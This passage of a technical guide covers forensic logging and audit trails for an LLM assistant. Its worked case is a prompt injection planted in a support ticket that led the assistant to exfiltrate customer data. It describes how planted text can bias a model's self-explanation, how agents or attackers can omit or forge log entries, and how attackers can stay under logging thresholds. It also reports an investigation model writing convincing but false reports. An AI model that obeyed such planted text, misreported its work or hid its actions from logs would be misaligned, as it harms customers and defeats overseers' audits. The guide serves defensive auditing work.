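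The shop's harmless morning has this pattern too. The three customer numbers in the third query came from the tickets table, so a test that removed the ticket rows would show that they strongly influenced the query. On the morning of the attack, the same test would show a strong influence from message 55304. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to read what each text contributed and compare it with what the employee asked for. The ticket rows supplied numbers for a lookup that the summary needed, whereas the message supplied a new task.

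### The model's own explanation

Asking the model why it wrote the query takes far less computation than any of these tests, and the answer is usually easy to read. In the tests of TracLLM, the small Llama model did badly at finding planted instructions when asked to cite the texts behind its output. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a stronger model, which had a precision of 0.74 on the same documents, compared with TracLLM's 0.94. For planted facts, GPT-4o was about as good as TracLLM, and clearly better on one of the three datasets, at 0.88 against 0.80.

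The researchers then simulated the attacker's response by adding a sentence such as "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts. GPT-4o's precision for planted facts fell from 0.88 to 0.50 on one dataset and from 0.77 to 0.37 on another. The model read the attacker's text when it wrote its explanation, so that text could influence the explanation as well as the original output. A model asked for its reasons generates new text from its context rather than looking up a stored account of how it reached the earlier output.

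A plausible explanation can mislead even without an attacker. The company that Li and colleagues worked with used a language model to investigate alerts, and the tool reported a high success rate. When people checked its reports, the verified success rate was only 64.7 per cent, mainly because the model had written convincing but wrong accounts.

Reasons the model wrote during the attack are better evidence than reasons it gives later, because they are part of that run's output. If the record of call 3 included a note that the customer in ticket 8821 had requested a list, the investigator would know where to look first. But the attacker could also have told the model to add a SQL comment saying the query was for a newsletter. In either case, the investigator can test the stated reason by removing the text it refers to and running the call again.

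If employee A asked the assistant the next day why it had read the customer table, the answer would be even less reliable. The middleware might start a new conversation without the ticket, so the model would have only the question. It could suggest that it had needed customer names for the summary, which was the reason on the morning when the read was harmless.

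## Keeping the record trustworthy, lawful and affordable

The shop's record of 6 October is good evidence only if nobody can alter it afterwards. It also contains customers' messages and email addresses, so the shop has to protect it and justify keeping it. The shop also has to pay to store it.

### Who should write the log

In the shop, the middleware both runs the commands and writes the trace of them, so an attacker who took control of it could delete the entries about a theft or replace them with harmless ones. Employees may also have a motive to alter the trace. A developer, for example, might want to hide a mistake that exposed the customer table.

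NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, addresses both cases. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two of its entries, AC-5 on separating people's duties and AU-9 on protecting audit information from unauthorised change and deletion. The shop could apply them like this:

1. The middleware sends each entry to a log service on another machine as soon as the event happens.
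2. The middleware's account on that service can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Storage with this restriction is called append-only.
3. The people who run the assistant have no administrator rights on the log service.
4. The log service copies its entries to write-once storage, which refuses all changes and deletions until a set date.

These steps protect old entries better than new ones. Someone who took over the middleware at 09:12 could send false entries from then on, and the log service couldn't recognise them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own logging system, which can protect only earlier records once an attacker controls the agent's machine. In the theft through ticket 8821, nobody took over the middleware and it worked as designed, so its entries would have been accurate.

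### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes changes to old entries visible. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the logging software computes the new entry's own hash from both:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed value such as a row of zeros. A shortened log of the theft could look like this, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the usual 64:

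| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `messages`, 3 rows | 0000 | 6f1a |
| 2 | Read `customers`, 40,000 rows | 6f1a | b7e2 |
| 3 | Posted reply to ticket 8821 | b7e2 | 41fc |

Suppose a forger changes "40,000 rows" to "3 rows" in entry 2 to hide the size of the theft. The table shows how much the forger must alter before a check finds no error.

| Change | Result of the check |
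|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | The new text gives the hash 9d04, but entry 2 still lists b7e2 |
| Also entry 2's own hash, to 9d04 | Entry 3 still lists b7e2 as the previous hash |
| Also the previous hash in entry 3, to 9d04 | Entry 3 now gives the hash e650, but still lists 41fc |
| Also entry 3's own hash, to e650 | No error |

Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can make all four changes. But the last hash is then e650 instead of 41fc, and anyone who has a copy of 41fc that the forger can't reach can detect the forgery by comparing the two. Every entry affects the last hash, so a saved copy of that one short value is enough to reveal a change to any entry up to that point.

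Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by changing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain chain exposed the tampering at every position except the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a combined hash for every 100 entries exposed the tampering there too. Neither method exposed a complete alternative log with its own consistent hashes. The researchers detected that by publishing the combined hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily rewrite.

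Writing an entry with all these protections took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. For the shop's 100,000 commands a day, that is about five seconds of computing and 51 megabytes. Publishing the hashes on a blockchain would cost about $2.30 a day at the prices the researchers assumed, but the shop probably doesn't need to. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for internal audits, and they recommend public blockchains for disputes between parties that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. The shop could email its latest hash to its outside accountant every hour. A forger could then change only entries written since the last email without being caught.

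### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can pass every check even if an important event was never logged. If the middleware never writes an entry for the customer query, the entries before and after the query link to each other and all the hashes are correct. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, which omitted some files that Copilot had read, could have passed such a check.

halo-record is a small open-source package that writes a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals. The project's page, *halo-record*, advertises an "audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". The same page explains that the operator can delete a bad day and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. The slogan is therefore true only if the operator also uses a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*,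 quotes the package's developer, Brian Kuan, as saying that its users are still mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

Suppose a witness stores the log's entry count, 50,000, and its latest hash at noon. If someone then deletes four of the morning's entries and rebuilds the chain, neither the count nor the hash will match. This check can show that nobody removed an entry after it was counted, but it can't detect events that the software never recorded, so halo-record goes too far in presenting it as proof of completeness.

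*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves formally that a check that reads only an agent's log cannot rule out that the agent did something forbidden and left it out. The log would be identical if the agent had done only what it was allowed to do, so signatures and hashes don't help. Telling the two cases apart requires a record from a second writer that neither the agent nor its operators control.

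*Hearsay* (2026) describes a separate process that logs every request to the model and every reply, chains the entries, and has a public service timestamp the latest one. A program then compares this ledger with the agent's own record. Anything only in the ledger is an omission, and anything only in the agent's record is an invention or a rewrite. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and inventions, while the outside log flagged all 28. These results come from a single preprint, but the proof does predict that the hash chain would flag none. The ledger records what the agent wrote to the model, which may be false.

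The shop's database already writes its own audit log, separate from the middleware's traces. If each command has a trace identifier in a SQL comment, a nightly program can compare the two logs. A database entry without a trace could be a command that bypassed the middleware. A trace without a database entry could be an invented record or a sign that someone had turned off the database's logging. This comparison doesn't cover the prompts, which need an independent record between the middleware and the model.

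A mismatch between two logs does not by itself show what caused it. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record shows which explanation is right.

### Deleting rows in Snowflake

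Snowflake's *AI_OBSERVABILITY_EVENTS table* explains that nobody can modify rows in the table that holds traces from the company's agent service. Only administrators with a particular role can delete rows, and the role exists so that they can clear out old records. Ordinary event tables have looser rules, and users can delete selected rows or empty the whole table, according to Snowflake's *Working with event tables*.

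An intruder who obtained the administrator's role could therefore delete the trace of a theft but couldn't rewrite it. A gap in the traces wouldn't prove deletion, because Snowflake delivers this telemetry on a best-effort basis and occasionally drops a span. An investigator could find gaps by matching request identifiers in the traces against those in the billing views, which Snowflake treats as the authoritative source for costs. Because Snowflake writes both records, this comparison is a weaker check on Snowflake than on the customer's administrators.

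### A second copy of the customer data

A full log creates new risks. It contains text that attackers wrote, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that such text can mislead a language model that reads the log to look for attacks. The log also copies personal data out of the database. The record of call 4 alone contains the 200 stolen names and addresses, and over a year the log would collect the messages of everyone who contacted support. The database's rules on who may read what would not apply to the log, so a thief who failed to get the customer list through the assistant could try to get it from the log.

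Operators have four main ways to reduce this risk. The table applies each to the theft of 6 October.

| Method | What investigators would still have | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: software removes personal data before it writes the entry | The order of events, the commands and most of the hostile paragraph | The stolen addresses, and any part of the paragraph that resembled personal data |
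| Hashing: the log contains hashes instead of text | A way to check whether a surviving copy is what the model read | The paragraph, if no copy survives |
| Encryption with restricted access | Everything, for people with the key | Everything, if the shop loses or destroys the key |
| Short retention | Everything until the deletion date | Everything after it |

Redaction can miss private data and delete useful evidence. halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments, and according to Zorz its redaction searches for common formats of secrets and personal data. Such a search easily finds an email address but could miss a customer's description of an illness. If the hostile paragraph asked the assistant to send the list to a particular address, redaction would permanently remove that address from the record, even though it may be the best clue to the attacker's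 identity.

Hashes can also identify stolen data that the shop still has. If the log contained a separate hash for each stolen email address, the shop could hash every address in its customer table and find the 200 that matched. But a thief who had the log and a list of email addresses could do the same, so hashes of short values don't make people anonymous. Mixing a key into each hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

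Encryption preserves the most evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that derives a key for each batch of entries from one master secret, and a key for each entry from its batch key. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. Anyone who gets a batch key can read the whole batch. To erase an entry for good, the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, or the software could compute the entry's key again.

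Snowflake announced in *Account Privilege READ UNREDACTED AI OBSERVABILITY EVENTS TABLE* that, from 24 April 2026, reading the full text of agent traces would require a privilege that no role would have by default.

Short retention is the simplest method, but the evidence survives only if someone notices the attack before the records are deleted. The shop learned of the theft after 45 days, so keeping records for 90 days would have been enough.

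Deleting logged text doesn't have to break the log's hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls and keeps its log off the agent's machine. When an entry reaches its retention limit, the software clears the encrypted text but keeps the row, and records the clearing as a new entry. The chain covers hashes of the content, so it can still be verified. The shop could use the same design to keep encrypted text for 90 days, and the hashes, identifiers, table names and row counts for longer.

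### What EU law requires

Two EU laws pull in different directions. The AI Act requires operators of some systems to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data organisations may keep. The AI Act's logging duties are in three articles:

| Article | Who it concerns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, the companies that put a system on the market | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
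| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The six-month periods come from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. Both articles allow other EU or national law, especially data protection law, to set a different period. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so operators should check the current text before relying on these periods.

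These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are AI systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI in products that already have EU safety rules, listed in Annex I. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes a heavier burden on companies than expected to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities.

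An assistant that queries a database of job applications to filter candidates for a recruiter would normally be high-risk. The shop's assistant, which summarises support tickets, probably isn't, so these articles would not require the shop to log anything.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A provider could therefore record events automatically and still lack the text that caused a command. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval.

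The GDPR applies to the shop if it is based in the EU or sells to people there, whether or not its assistant is high-risk. Article 5 limits personal data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also bars organisations from keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days for logs, so the shop has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

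The shop has a reasonable case for keeping full text for a limited time, because a log without the text the model read could not show why the model ran the customer query. This doesn't justify letting every developer read customers' messages, or keeping them for years in case they prove useful. Hashed email addresses are still personal data if the shop can match them to customers. It is less certain whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

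### What full records cost to store

Suppose the shop makes 100,000 model requests a day, one for each generated command, and each full record takes 50 kilobytes:

- 100,000 × 50 kB = 5 GB a day
- 5 GB × 365 ≈ 1.8 TB a year, before compression

Storing a full year of records would cost about $37 a month at an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month. Extra copies, search indexes and monitoring services that charge by volume could multiply that cost. A company with a hundred times the traffic would collect about 180 TB a year. For the shop, privacy is a better reason than cost for deleting old text.

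Much of the text also repeats from one model call to the next. If each of ten model calls in a run adds 5 kB, saving the whole context every time takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275 kB. Saving each piece of text once, and listing the hashes of the pieces in each call's record, takes about 50 kB. If a customer asks the shop to erase a message, it also has only one copy to delete, instead of one in every call that included the message. But losing that copy damages every record that refers to it.

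### Keeping full records only for risky commands

Operators can save more space by keeping full text only for commands that look risky. The shop might keep it for writes, reads of the `email` column, results of more than 100 rows and replies to customers. If one request in twenty qualified, the shop would store 250 MB a day instead of 5 GB.

Such a rule can be much broader than an alarm, because nobody has to check the extra records. A thousand unnecessary ones take up only 50 MB. The column, the row count and the reply would each be enough for the rule to cover the theft of 6 October.

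The shop would have to apply the rule to whole runs, because the hostile paragraph reached the model through a routine read of `messages`. If the shop stored each piece of text once and judged each command separately, it could keep the record of the customer query but discard the paragraph that record refers to.

Even when applied to whole runs, the rule would discard evidence of several attacks:

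- **Falsified answers.** The planted job description in Pedro and colleagues' test took effect through an ordinary read.
- **Combined totals.** The insider who subtracts one tax total from another runs two harmless queries, possibly days apart.
- **Failed attempts.** Refused requests, which can show an attacker trying out wordings, may run no command at all.
- **Poisoned documents.** The request that adds a document to the index looks routine, so the rule would discard the record of who supplied it.

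An attacker who learns the rule can also stay just within its limits, for example by taking 100 names at a time without their email addresses.

Dividing the records by age works better. The shop could keep every record in full for 90 days, which takes about 450 GB, and after that only the risky runs and any under investigation. Every attack in the list would then leave full evidence for three months. The record of who supplied each document is small, and the shop should keep it for as long as the document remains in the index. For a high-risk system, the logs that the AI Act covers would have to be kept for at least six months.
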